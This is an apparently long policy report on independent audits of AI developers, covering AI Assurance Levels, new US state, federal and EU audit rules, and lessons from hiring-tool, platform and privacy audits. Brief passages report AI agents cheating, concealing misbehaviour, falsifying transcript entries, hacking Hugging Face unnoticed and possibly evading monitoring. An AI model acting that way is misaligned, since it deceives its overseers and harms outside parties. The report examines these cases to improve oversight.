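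OpenAI accused Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni of a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on sensitive information. It denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out. The three disputed this and accused the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's statements about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

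The public evidence does not show which account is right. Both could be, since an employee could break a rule on confidential information while telling an evaluator something important about safety. Either way, other employees who are unsure what they may tell an evaluator have a strong reason to say less, and the evaluator may never learn what they left out. An agreement could reduce this problem by stating which staff may speak to the evaluator without managers present, and what they may discuss.

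### The AI Assurance Levels

An "independent evaluation" can mean a few days of queries or several months inside a company. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to help readers distinguish such evaluations. The levels indicate how much confidence an audit can justify, regardless of whether the company's result is good or bad.

| Level | What the auditor sees | What the auditor can conclude | Status in January 2026 |
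|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mostly information from the company, about a particular system | Whether that system has certain properties, if the company's information is accurate | The peak of current practice; recommended as a baseline for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, with less reliance on the company's statements | How well the company manages risks more broadly | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
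| AAL-3 | The full range of relevant systems and processes, with fewer assumptions | More reliable conclusions about the company as a whole | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough to test the company's honesty | That the company has not deceived the auditor in any way that matters | Not yet feasible |

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol appears to fit AAL-1. METR tested one model and relied on OpenAI's figures when the test gave no clear answer. The Frontier Risk Report went further because it covered internal models and non-public evidence about how companies control them.

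The embedded arrangements came months after the paper and seem to be moving towards AAL-2. METR's access at Anthropic probably comes closest. An embedded assessor with a single narrow task may learn a lot about that task but be unable to say much about the company. The Hugging Face investigation is hard to assign a level for the same reason. The researchers saw raw evidence that few outsiders get, but could not follow it beyond the seven questions. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to adjust their scope as issues emerge.

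AAL-4 concerns deception by the company, but in this incident the false entries in the Hugging Face transcripts came from the company's AI agents. An honest company could therefore hand over falsified logs without knowing it. Auditors would need records that the agents cannot alter, as well as evidence that the company has not altered them.

### Why audit the whole company?

Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors should examine the whole company, including models it uses only internally. They warn against "abstraction errors", in which someone tests one component and draws a conclusion about the overall risk. They say risk comes from how digital systems, computing hardware and governance interact, so even a rigorous test of a model can't establish that its developer is safe. For example, an auditor might find that a model refuses to help with cyberattacks, even though the developer's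 poor security would let a thief copy the model and remove its safeguards.

Under one proposal, audits would cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, weak information security, and wider social effects such as addiction to AI. A single audit could focus on one of these if other audits covered the rest.

The Hugging Face incident supports their case. The main model involved was internal, so an audit of OpenAI's public products would not have included it. The agents could also reach each other through a shared software cache, a fault in the surrounding systems that no test of the model alone would have found.

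In its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR noted that the model cheated and concealed misbehaviour, but was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had detected and reported this. Twelve days after METR published that view, the first message appeared on the ExploitGym board. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI was unaware that its agents were attacking Hugging Face. METR had warned in June that models might learn to evade monitoring, and that an evaluator could not rule this out without deep access to internal systems.

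Company-wide audits also have drawbacks. They expose more trade secrets and give attackers another organisation to target. They also require experts in security and governance as well as AI, whom a team of 20 is unlikely to have. Brundage and colleagues suggest that small evaluators subcontract or work in groups. But on a fixed budget, interviews and reviews of board minutes leave auditors less time to test the model.

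Auditors could limit the cost by examining different parts of a company at different intervals. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors review slow-changing matters such as governance periodically, investigate again after a new release or serious incident, and use automated checks for systems that change daily. An auditor could then test a model after each update without repeating every interview.

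## What do AI laws tell auditors to check?

Under most new AI laws, auditors check whether a company follows its own safety rules, but the laws don't specify whether auditors run the AI system. Among the American measures of 2026, only Illinois's SB 315 requires companies to hire an auditor. European rules cover testing more fully, but the EU's AI Act lets most makers of high-risk systems assess themselves, and Europe's strongest commitment to outside testing is in a voluntary code.

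### Illinois SB 315

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), signed in July 2026, requires "large frontier developers" to hire an outside auditor every year. These are companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The requirement starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later.

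The auditor checks whether the developer complied with one section of the Act. That section mainly requires the developer to publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a document that explains how it handles catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic if a model could contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or to over $1 billion in property damage, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon. The framework must cover ten subjects, including dangerous capabilities, protecting the model from theft and the developer's internal use of its models. The developer chooses its own tests and thresholds.

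Suppose a developer's framework requires staff to ask every new model 400 questions about making pathogens, and the company to add safeguards if the model answers more than 20% correctly. The records show a score of 15%, and the auditor confirms that staff tested the right version, marked the answers properly and sent the result to whoever approved the release. Staff may have tested the model without a search engine, though, and an outsider who gave it one would have got a score of 35%. The developer would still have complied, because the framework requires only the staff's test. The auditor could raise the problem anyway, because every report must include a detailed assessment of internal controls, and a test that misses a dangerous ability is a badly designed control. But an auditor who didn't run the model could only suspect that the test had missed something.

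The Act neither requires nor forbids the auditor to run a model. The auditor gets access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer publishes under the Act. An auditor could argue that the model is one of these materials. But the Act also lets developers restrict note-taking and copying and insist that the review take place on their premises, which suggests that its drafters had documents in mind. It doesn't specify who decides what is necessary if the auditor and developer disagree. Auditors must follow generally accepted auditing standards, but accountants' lists of procedures don't include running a system.

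A developer's framework could still lead to live testing. Each developer must describe in it how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and safeguards. It must also publish a summary with each new model stating how far outside evaluators were involved, though it may lawfully report that they weren't involved at all. If the framework promises that outsiders will test every model, the auditor has to check that they did. A developer that breaks the promise risks a penalty, so a cautious lawyer might advise promising less.

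The Act's rules on pay remove only the most obvious conflicts of interest. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the results. But the developer still picks and pays the auditor, and can hire a different one the next year if it dislikes the findings. The Act also doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether an evaluator that receives free use of a developer's models could audit that developer.

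The auditor's report must state whether the developer "substantially complied", a term the Act doesn't define, and describe any material deviations. It must also disclose conflicts of interest, the audit's methods and the nature of the information the auditor reviewed. This last requirement should let readers see whether the auditor ran any tests. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It may redact trade secrets and security details if it explains what kind of information it removed and why. State officials can ask for the report, but the Act entitles them only to a redacted version.

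A developer that skips the audit, fails to follow its own framework or makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the first penalty is at most 0.2% of that revenue. Only the state's Attorney General can sue. The Act sets no penalty for an auditor who signs a careless report.

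It also protects employees who work on safety incidents when they report serious dangers or violations to state or federal authorities, or to certain people inside the company. These protections don't mention reports to the auditor. An employee who remembers the dismissals at OpenAI might therefore report a concern to the Attorney General but hesitate to tell the auditor.

### California's verifiers and registry

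California has regulated AI auditors without requiring anyone to hire them. Both of its laws date from 9 September 2026.

SB 813, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write criteria for "independent verification organizations", which are auditors the agency designates for their expertise in assessing AI risks. They may charge reasonable market rates, but the fee may not depend on the result. They must also report every year on their methods and on funding changes that affect their independence.

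A company can still benefit from an audit if someone sues over harm from its AI system, because an audit that followed one of the identified standards is relevant, though not conclusive, evidence. A company that wants an audit for this reason will look for the cheapest one that meets the standard, so the audit's rigor depends largely on how demanding the agency makes its criteria.

The agency could choose to favour live testing. Applicants must tell it which benchmarks, metrics and methods they plan to use, and it must consider whether they can assess the risks of a system or model "in operation". But the law defines a covered AI audit as a check of the "internal controls, processes, or systems" a company needs in order to comply with state law. An earlier draft, analysed by a California Assembly committee, also included audits of whether the AI system itself complied. The enacted wording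 shifts the focus from the AI system to the company's controls and processes around it. It still allows live tests, because some controls are software. For example, an auditor who sends a chatbot many forbidden requests to check its content filter is testing a control by running the system.

The companion law, AB 1405, creates a public registry. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or carry out a covered AI audit without registering, according to the enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). A firm that only measures how a model behaves, without assessing controls, might not need to register.

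Unlike the Illinois law, AB 1405 requires the auditor to disclose any material gaps in the evidence, systems or access available for the audit. If a developer supplied test results but refused to let the auditor query the model, the auditor would have to disclose this in the report if it mattered to the conclusion. The auditor gives the report to the audited company, but the law doesn't require the company to publish it.

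Registered auditors may not evaluate work they materially designed or carried out for the client. For example, an evaluator that helped a developer build a monitoring system would have to leave that system's audit to someone else, which could be difficult in a field with so few specialists. Nobody who held a relevant job at the client in the past 12 months may work on its audit. Licensed accountants can meet the independence and reporting rules by following their own professional standards, if the report covers the required subjects. This makes it easier for accounting firms, which are used to auditing controls, to enter the market.

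Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that the two laws were a first step and that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit". The legal deadlines are in 2028 and 2029, so audits in 2027 will mostly be voluntary.

### Virginia's study

Virginia's HB 797 orders a legislative commission to study whether the state should have a framework for independent verifiers, and to report by 1 November 2026. It does not regulate auditors or companies. The text in the Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Uncodified Acts* (2026) requires the commission to consider whether measurable indicators of AI risk exist and how well current methods can judge safeguards. If the commission recommends a framework, it must also assess whether the state could license verifiers. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* suggests legislators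 could be considering a licensing bill in early 2027. The coalition campaigns for such laws and advised lawmakers on them.

Virginia's question about measurement also applies to the other states. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors intend. METR's time-horizon test of GPT-5.6 Sol was inconclusive, which shows why a legislature might hesitate to require a particular test. Developers could also train their models to pass a required test. But a law can give auditors the right to run a model without specifying a test, and neither Illinois nor California has clearly given them that right.

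### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump signed a voluntary accord, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies promised to set up "robust internal controls" and to work with an "independent external auditor" who assesses whether the controls work (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). A committee of each company's board will evaluate the internal and external auditors' reports. The controls are meant to monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, and to keep the models from hacking into technical systems (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

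Taken literally, this goes further than what Illinois requires. An auditor who wants to know whether a control stops models from hacking has good reason to test what happens when a model tries, or to attack the control directly, as METR did with Anthropic's monitoring. But another auditor might sample 25 alerts from the monitoring system, confirm that someone followed up on each, and conclude that the control works. The reported commitments don't rule out the second approach.

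In December, the companies agreed on dates, which Stan (2026), in *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December*, took from a White House statement:

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

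The auditor's deadline thus comes a month before the deadline for the standards the auditor will presumably apply. Starting early could help if the auditor persuades the company to write testable standards. But the company could also finish its standards after signing the auditor's contract, and set them at a level it knows it can meet.

The published commitments don't specify who qualifies as an auditor, what access the auditor gets, whether anyone outside the board will see the report, or when the auditor must finish. A company could meet the deadline by signing a contract on December 31 for a review of its policies. Anthropic and OpenAI might name evaluators who already work inside their offices, which would give the auditor far more to examine than a policy review would.

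The government also cannot force a company to do better. Stan (2026) reports in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and that the task force overseeing it has no statutory authority. The companies do have some reason to keep their word because, according to the accord, its steps might later become law.

### The federal bills

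Three proposals in Congress would give the government a larger role. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, according to a comparison in Transformer, a publication on AI policy (*The strongest AI bills yet*, December 2026). None has become law, and Duball reports that Trump opposes federal legislation.

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so evaluators would have to find their criteria elsewhere. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. An official deciding whether to approve a model would have a strong reason to ask for test results, though these could come from the developer rather than an outside auditor.

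The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would require AI companies to host government evaluators, similar to the embedded assessors that Anthropic and OpenAI have invited in. The draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against other people, which should give developers more reason to find faults before release. Most of its measures would take effect after 18 months.

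A federal law would not automatically replace the audits Illinois requires. None of the three bills overrides stronger state laws. Illinois lets developers follow federal rules instead of its own only if those rules require independent third-party audits at least substantially equivalent to those in SB 315. Federal rules that relied entirely on government evaluators might not qualify, and developers would then have to undergo both the federal evaluations and the Illinois audits.

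### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires a conformity assessment before a company sells a high-risk AI system in the EU. The assessment checks the system against rules on matters such as data quality, accuracy and human oversight. Article 43 determines who carries it out.

For most of the high-risk uses that the Act lists, including hiring, credit scoring and exam marking, the company assesses itself under Annex VI. It checks its quality management system and technical documentation, and confirms that its design process matches the documentation. The maker of the invented hiring tool could therefore sell it in Europe based on its engineer's faulty check, whereas New York City requires an outside bias audit of such tools.

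The rules are stricter for biometric systems, such as face recognition. Their makers can assess themselves only if they have applied harmonised standards (European technical standards that companies can follow to show compliance) or equivalent specifications from the European Commission. Otherwise they need a notified body, a private organisation that an EU state designates to assess products before sale. AI used as a safety component in certain regulated products, such as lifts, goes through that product's usual assessment procedure, which may also involve a notified body.

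Under Annex VII, the notified body reviews documents first. It audits the quality management system and examines the technical documentation, with access to the training and test data where relevant. If it needs more evidence, it can ask the company for it or tell the company to run further tests. It must run adequate tests itself only if the company's tests don't satisfy it. It can get access to the trained model and its parameters only after exhausting all other reasonable ways of checking. After issuing a certificate, it periodically audits the quality system and may run additional tests during those audits.

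Assessors therefore test a system themselves only when they have doubts. If the hiring tool needed a notified body, an assessor would have grounds to test it only after noticing that dates were missing from the stored CVs. The company usually chooses and pays the notified body, so an assessor on a fixed fee also keeps more of it by not running tests. For biometric systems meant for police, immigration or asylum authorities, a public authority takes the notified body's place, which removes that incentive.

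The Act also puts documents first for public bodies that protect fundamental rights. They can ask a market regulator to organise a test of a high-risk system if its documentation doesn't show whether someone broke the law.

These high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026).

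### Outside tests in the EU's code of practice

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, the kind that underlie chatbots. Developers of the most capable ones must evaluate them, including with simulated attacks, but the Act does not require them to use outside evaluators. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* (2025) adds outside testing for developers that sign its safety chapter. They commit to having qualified, independent evaluators run their models, rather than read about them, to test for systemic risks such as help with biological weapons.

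A developer doesn't need outside evaluators if its model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already gone through the process, or if it searched early and found nobody qualified. The exception for failed searches could become important because qualified evaluators are scarce. After release, signatories must give some outside evaluators free access to their most capable models, including versions with the fewest safeguards, and must not retaliate against them for publishing what they find.

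Signing the code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, while Meta refused and has to show in other ways that it complies with the Act. Since August 2026, the Commission has also been able to evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, whether or not the developer signed the code. It can demand access to the model or its source code for this purpose. No American regulator has this power under the state laws described here. The Commission is not required to use it, so models may go years without such an evaluation.

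The table leaves out the EU's Digital Services Act, which already requires yearly outside audits of the largest online platforms.

| Law or agreement | Who hires the auditor | Who pays | What the auditor examines | Must the auditor run the AI? | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | The developer; pay cannot depend on results | Compliance with the Act and the developer's framework; internal controls | No, but the Act does not forbid it | 1 January 2028 |
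| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Any company that wants an audit | Usually the company; pay for designated verifiers cannot depend on results | Controls, processes or systems needed to comply with state law | No; the agency's criteria could favour it | Criteria by 1 January 2028; registration from 1 January 2029 |
| Virginia HB 797 | Nobody; it orders a study | Not applicable | Not applicable | No | Study due 1 November 2026 |
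| White House accord | Each of the six companies | Not specified | Whether internal controls work | Not specified | Auditor hired by 31 December 2026; no date for finishing |
| Federal bills | A new federal regulator would oversee evaluations | Not settled | Dangers of advanced models | Details differ by bill | None is law |
| EU AI Act, Annex VI | Nobody; the company assesses itself | The company | Its own quality system and technical documentation | No outside auditor | 2 December 2027 |
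| EU AI Act, Annex VII | The company, in most cases | The company, in most cases | Quality system and technical documentation | Only if the company's own tests are unsatisfactory | 2 December 2027 |
| EU code of practice | The developer, if it has signed | Not fixed; access after release is free | The model's systemic risks | Yes, with two exceptions | August 2025 |

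## What have compulsory audits of algorithms and platforms produced?

Compulsory audits have exposed unequal results from hiring tools and rule violations by large online platforms, but the auditors seldom ran the algorithms themselves. The AI laws of 2026 have no track record yet, so the evidence comes from three older regimes: New York City's law on hiring tools, the EU's Digital Services Act, and the privacy orders of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC).

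### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers from using certain automated tools for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. Employers must post a summary of the results on their websites and tell candidates about the tools. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has enforced the law since 5 July 2023.

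The audit is mainly a calculation. The auditor works out what share of each sex and each racial or ethnic group the tool selected, and does the same for combinations such as Black women. Dividing each group's rate by the rate of the most selected group gives its impact ratio. Here is an invented example:

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 200 | 100 | 50% | 50 ÷ 50 = 1.0 |
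| Women | 200 | 60 | 30% | 30 ÷ 50 = 0.6 |

Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that US regulators use, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.6 has complied with it and may keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply.

If a tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median. This comparison can miss a large gap in who gets interviewed. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, so the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 1.0. If the employer interviews only the top 20 applicants, and 15 are men and 5 are women, the ratio for interviews is 0.33.

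The law doesn't cover age or disability. The invented hiring tool that marks down older applicants could therefore get a perfect result every year.

### Records, random numbers and missing applicants

Auditors don't have to run the tool. The city's rules let them use historical data, meaning records of how the tool treated real applicants, or test data if there are too few records. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) collected 44 published reports containing 116 audits. Three quarters of the reports used historical data and 16% used test data. The researchers could not identify the data source for the rest.

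Unlike an auditor's made-up CVs, historical data shows what happened to real applicants. But an auditor may pool records from several employers that use the same tool, and readers often cannot tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the report. Test data was sometimes worse. One audit used applicant scores from a random number generator, which can't reveal anything about the tool.

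Many applicants also don't state their sex or race, and 83% of the audits lacked this information for some applicants. Suppose another 50 people applied in the example above without stating their sex. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them, the selection rate for women would be 60 out of 250, and the impact ratio would fall to 0.48. If the tool selected all 50, the ratio would rise to 0.88. Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the published audits that gave the necessary figures. They found that 70% of the impact ratios could be below 0.8 under this extreme assumption, compared with 28% if the missing applicants resembled the others.

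*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) points out that the rules also leave the auditor to decide how to get access to the algorithm and what evidence to collect. In practice, the vendor has much control over both, because the law applies to employers, most of whom license their tools, and the auditor may need data from a company that has no duty to provide it. Auditors interviewed for a companion study to *Null Compliance*, described below, said that vendors' secrecy agreements sometimes blocked them. One said that it would be easy to pick records that gave "stellar results", though none admitted to doing so. Another had a client that lacked data on gender and assumed that half its applicants were women.

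### Employers that publish nothing

In late 2023, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers as if they were looking for a job, and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates (Wright and colleagues, 2024, *Null Compliance*). The study can't show whether the roughly 95% of employers with no audit report that the students could find broke the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it override a human conclusion. Each employer decides for itself whether this applies, and two employers using the same tool can reach different answers. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider who finds no report cannot tell whether the employer needed one.

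Employers can also commission an audit and then not publish it. Several auditors said in the interviews that clients had done this, and that many, perhaps most, of the tools on the market fell below the four-fifths threshold. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published reports that Wright and colleagues examined were below it. One employer had taken down a report with low ratios before the study began, for reasons not known outside the company.

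An employer has a financial reason not to publish its figures. The maximum fine is $1,500 a day for each violation, or about $550,000 a year, and a discrimination lawsuit that used the published figures could cost far more.

Still, Gerchick and colleagues found at least one unfavourable ratio, below 0.8, in 53% of the larger collection of audits. This is compatible with the earlier count because each audit reports many ratios, and one low figure is enough to include it in the 53%. The auditors reported these low figures even though employers had chosen and paid them, probably because the law prescribes the formula and leaves little room for judgement. Some auditors were generous where they had more freedom. One gave tools a "pass" even when it lacked demographic data for most applicants, and the researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

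The city has done little to check the reports. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public agencies, called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city had reviewed 32 published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The staff also tested the city's helpline by phoning in complaints about hiring tools, and 75% of their calls never reached the department responsible. The department has since agreed to make several changes, including asking for demonstrations of hiring tools where appropriate.

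### The EU's audits of the largest platforms

Article 37 of the Digital Services Act requires a yearly outside audit of online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The auditor checks compliance with rules on illegal content, advertising, the protection of minors, and the algorithms that choose what each user sees, known as recommender systems. The platform hires the auditor, sends the report to the European Commission, and publishes a version without confidential details.

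EY, KPMG and Deloitte carried out 17 of the first 19 audits under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), published in late 2024 (Albert, 2025, *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*). They worked under the ISAE 3000 standard, and the EU's rules call for reasonable assurance, the stronger of the two levels. But that assurance did not extend to the algorithms. In the YouTube report, EY declined to give "any form of assurance on the design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems", explaining that algorithms may not consistently work as intended. KPMG and Deloitte included similar statements in their reports. Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, calls EY's statement a white flag and argues that suspecting algorithms may not work as intended is a reason to test them.

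The rules gave EY some support, because they require auditors to test algorithmic systems only where they have "reasonable doubts". The EU's AI Act sets a similar condition for notified bodies. Holznagel argues that leaks and outside research have given auditors ample reason to doubt recommender systems, and that auditors are free to test even without such doubts.

Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Checkbox*, compared how auditors had checked the same three rules at four platforms.

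| What the auditor had to establish | YouTube (EY) | Facebook and Instagram (EY) | TikTok (KPMG) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users can change what the recommender system shows them | Compared its output before and after changing the options | Confirmed that the option existed and was easy to reach | Could not get enough evidence for the whole period |
| Minors see no ads based on profiling | "Validated with reasonable accuracy" that YouTube tells minors from adults, but gave no method or figures | Accepted the age that users state | Left age checks unexamined because of a Commission investigation |
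| Ads are not targeted using sensitive data, such as health | Confirmed that advertisers can't select such categories | Noted who was responsible for the data under the contract | Tested that the system blocks ads containing banned keywords |

Two of these checks, the comparison of YouTube's output and the keyword test at TikTok, were live tests or close to it, but both were narrow. The keyword test, for example, would not detect an advertiser who avoided every banned word but still reached people with an illness by targeting those who behave like patients. The public reports may understate the auditors' work, because the confidential annexes could describe further tests.

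KPMG, which audited TikTok, was franker than EY, which audited YouTube, about what it could not establish. KPMG wrote that "we could not obtain sufficient evidence to assess all the changes made" when judging whether TikTok's options had worked throughout the year. TikTok received a negative conclusion, while YouTube received a positive one for a claim without published figures. Readers who compare only the conclusions could therefore judge TikTok the worse platform because its auditor was more candid.

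Some faults would have been easy to find by using the service. Large platforms must offer a feed that is not based on profiling, and campaign groups complained that Facebook and Instagram did not keep this setting after a user chose it. Holznagel notes that EY did not mention the problem. An auditor could have found it by choosing the setting, closing the app and opening it again. Solarova and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers set up TikTok accounts that never commented on anything. TikTok said it had recommended 34% of the videos shown to these accounts because "you commented on similar videos". An auditor who relied on these explanations to learn how the system worked would have been misled.

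Tests of moderation were also limited. To check whether Facebook acknowledges reports of illegal content, EY "inspected a submission" and confirmed that Facebook sent a receipt. EY did not say whether it had tried different kinds of report or different accounts. Holznagel would have liked auditors to submit many reports and measure the response, as happened under an earlier German law on illegal content.

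The platforms also helped to define the standard they were audited against. EY's contract with Meta made Meta responsible for interpreting ambiguous terms in the Act, and EY used Meta's definitions where they existed. For example, Facebook defined "timely" handling of a complaint as 72 hours.

### Negative conclusions and missing ones

Auditors did find violations. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) counts the conclusions in both rounds, though KPMG audits some of these platforms itself. The share of conclusions on individual obligations that were negative fell from 11% in 2024 to 6% in 2025, while the share that were fully positive rose from 72% to 79%. The rest were positive with comments. These percentages exclude obligations on which the auditor gave no conclusion.

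The overall opinions are a poor guide to compliance. They look much harsher, since 19 of the 23 services in the 2025 round received a negative one, but X received its negative opinion because the Commission had so many investigations open, even though it had no negative conclusion on any single obligation. Facebook and Instagram, which were also under investigation, got no overall opinion.

Auditors reached no negative conclusions on the rules for recommender systems in 2025, whereas between 13% and 25% of their conclusions on each rule were negative the year before. Platforms had described their systems better, although many still gave too little detail about how the algorithm weighs different factors. On the rule that platforms must promptly tell people what they decided about reported content and how to appeal, the share of negative conclusions rose from 15% to 43%. Either auditors became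 much stricter or platforms got worse. Wikipedia, the only service with no negative conclusions in 2024, had the highest share of them in 2025.

KPMG's figures also suggest that auditors did more than read policies. In the first round, auditors mostly used substantive testing or a mixture of substantive and control testing. For recommender systems in 2025, no platform's controls were good enough for an auditor to rely on them alone. But a substantive test can consist of checking a sample of records, and the reports described the auditors' methods inconsistently. It is therefore impossible to count how many of these tests involved running the system.

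The largest gaps were in areas where the Commission was already investigating. In the 2024 audit of Facebook, EY gave no conclusion on 14 provisions, including those on assessing and reducing risks to society. EY said the Commission might hold important evidence that EY had not seen. An industry group to which EY, KPMG, Deloitte and BDO belong had recommended this approach. Albert suspects that the firms were also worried about liability if the Commission later contradicted them. Holznagel finds no such exemption in Article 37. As a result of the practice, a platform's auditor gives the least scrutiny to the rules the platform is most likely to have broken.

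### X changes its auditor

FTI Consulting, which audited X in the first round, did not follow the industry group. Although the Commission was already investigating how X managed risks to society, FTI examined this too and reached negative conclusions. It found, for instance, that X had not properly assessed how its recommender system affected these risks. X claimed to have a separate assessment of the risks from its use of data, but did not provide it.

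X declined to carry out FTI's recommendations on these points, citing the Commission's investigation and uncertainty about what the law required. It then hired BDO for the audit covering August 2024 to June 2025. BDO gave no conclusion on the matters the Commission was investigating.

X's change of auditor fits the worry that clients will replace critical auditors, but it is a single case, and X may have had other reasons. Of the 19 services in the first round, only X and AliExpress changed auditors for the second. Google, for example, reappointed EY. Nearly all 19 had received at least one negative conclusion, so most platforms kept an auditor that had criticised them. The risk of losing a client over a bad finding (*q* in the earlier model) therefore seems to have been low for ordinary violations, though it may be higher for findings that could support a large fine.

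The Commission's own investigations have had more visible consequences. By KPMG's count, the Commission had sent platforms 58 requests for information and opened 15 investigations by the time of the second round of audits. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million for breaking transparency rules, partly because X's public archive of advertisements lacked essential data and was hard to use.

### The FTC's privacy assessments

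In 2012 Facebook settled FTC charges that it had deceived users about their privacy. The FTC's order required the company to hire an independent professional to assess its privacy programme every two years for 20 years. Facebook chose PwC, which had to certify that the company's privacy controls were effective enough to provide reasonable assurance that users' information was protected.

In 2014, an app developer collected data on as many as 87 million Facebook users, most of whom had never used the app, and passed it to the political consulting firm Cambridge Analytica. Facebook learned of this in December 2015. PwC concluded that Facebook's controls were effective in both the two-year period when the developer collected the data and the two-year period when Facebook found out. The second conclusion may have been correct, because Facebook had by then cut off most apps' access to data about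 users' friends. The first is much harder to defend, because Facebook's policies prohibited developers from passing on such data but did not stop this developer from doing so.

The lawyer Megan Gray explained in 2018 how an assessor could reach such a conclusion. People often called these reviews audits, but the FTC's orders required only "assessments", and assessors could rely heavily on management's statements about its own privacy programme. An assessor could confirm that the company followed its stated practices without establishing whether those practices protected anyone.

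The FTC rewrote the requirement in 2019, when Facebook agreed to pay a $5 billion penalty. Under the new order, the assessor must gather facts, take samples and run tests independently, and may not rely primarily on management's assertions. The FTC must also approve the assessor. As in the Gujarat experiment, the regulator changed the auditor's instructions and the client's power over the appointment at the same time, so it would be hard to tell which change caused any improvement.

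### How far the wording and the choice of auditor explain the results

In all three regimes, the wording of the rule largely determined what auditors tested. New York's law prescribes a ratio for sex and race, and Gerchick and colleagues found that nearly every audit covered nothing else. PwC assessed controls because the FTC's first order called for that. The EU's rules let auditors skip testing the algorithm if they have no doubts, and most seem to have had few.

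However, the wording of the rules does not fully explain why audits differ. FTI and EY worked under the same article in the same year, but only FTI reached conclusions on the subjects the Commission was investigating. EY also tested YouTube's recommender options more directly than Facebook's, although the rule was identical.

Choosing their own auditors seems to have helped companies less than other kinds of discretion did. Auditors picked by employers still published low impact ratios, and auditors picked by platforms issued hundreds of critical comments and negative conclusions. But New York employers could decide that the law did not cover them or leave a report unpublished, and Meta could define the terms on which EY judged it. If a regulator appointed every auditor but left companies with these powers, many of the results would probably be the same.

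## What does financial auditing show about checking papers and checking facts?

Until 1939, American auditors could approve a company's inventory figure without seeing any of the goods. Auditors of large platforms can now similarly report on recommender systems without running them. Accountants changed their rules after a fraud at the drug company McKesson & Robbins, whose records were consistent with each other but listed goods that did not exist. The Wirecard scandal later showed that auditors could still rely too heavily on documents. At Enron, the main problem was the auditor's incentives.

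### A drug business that existed only on paper

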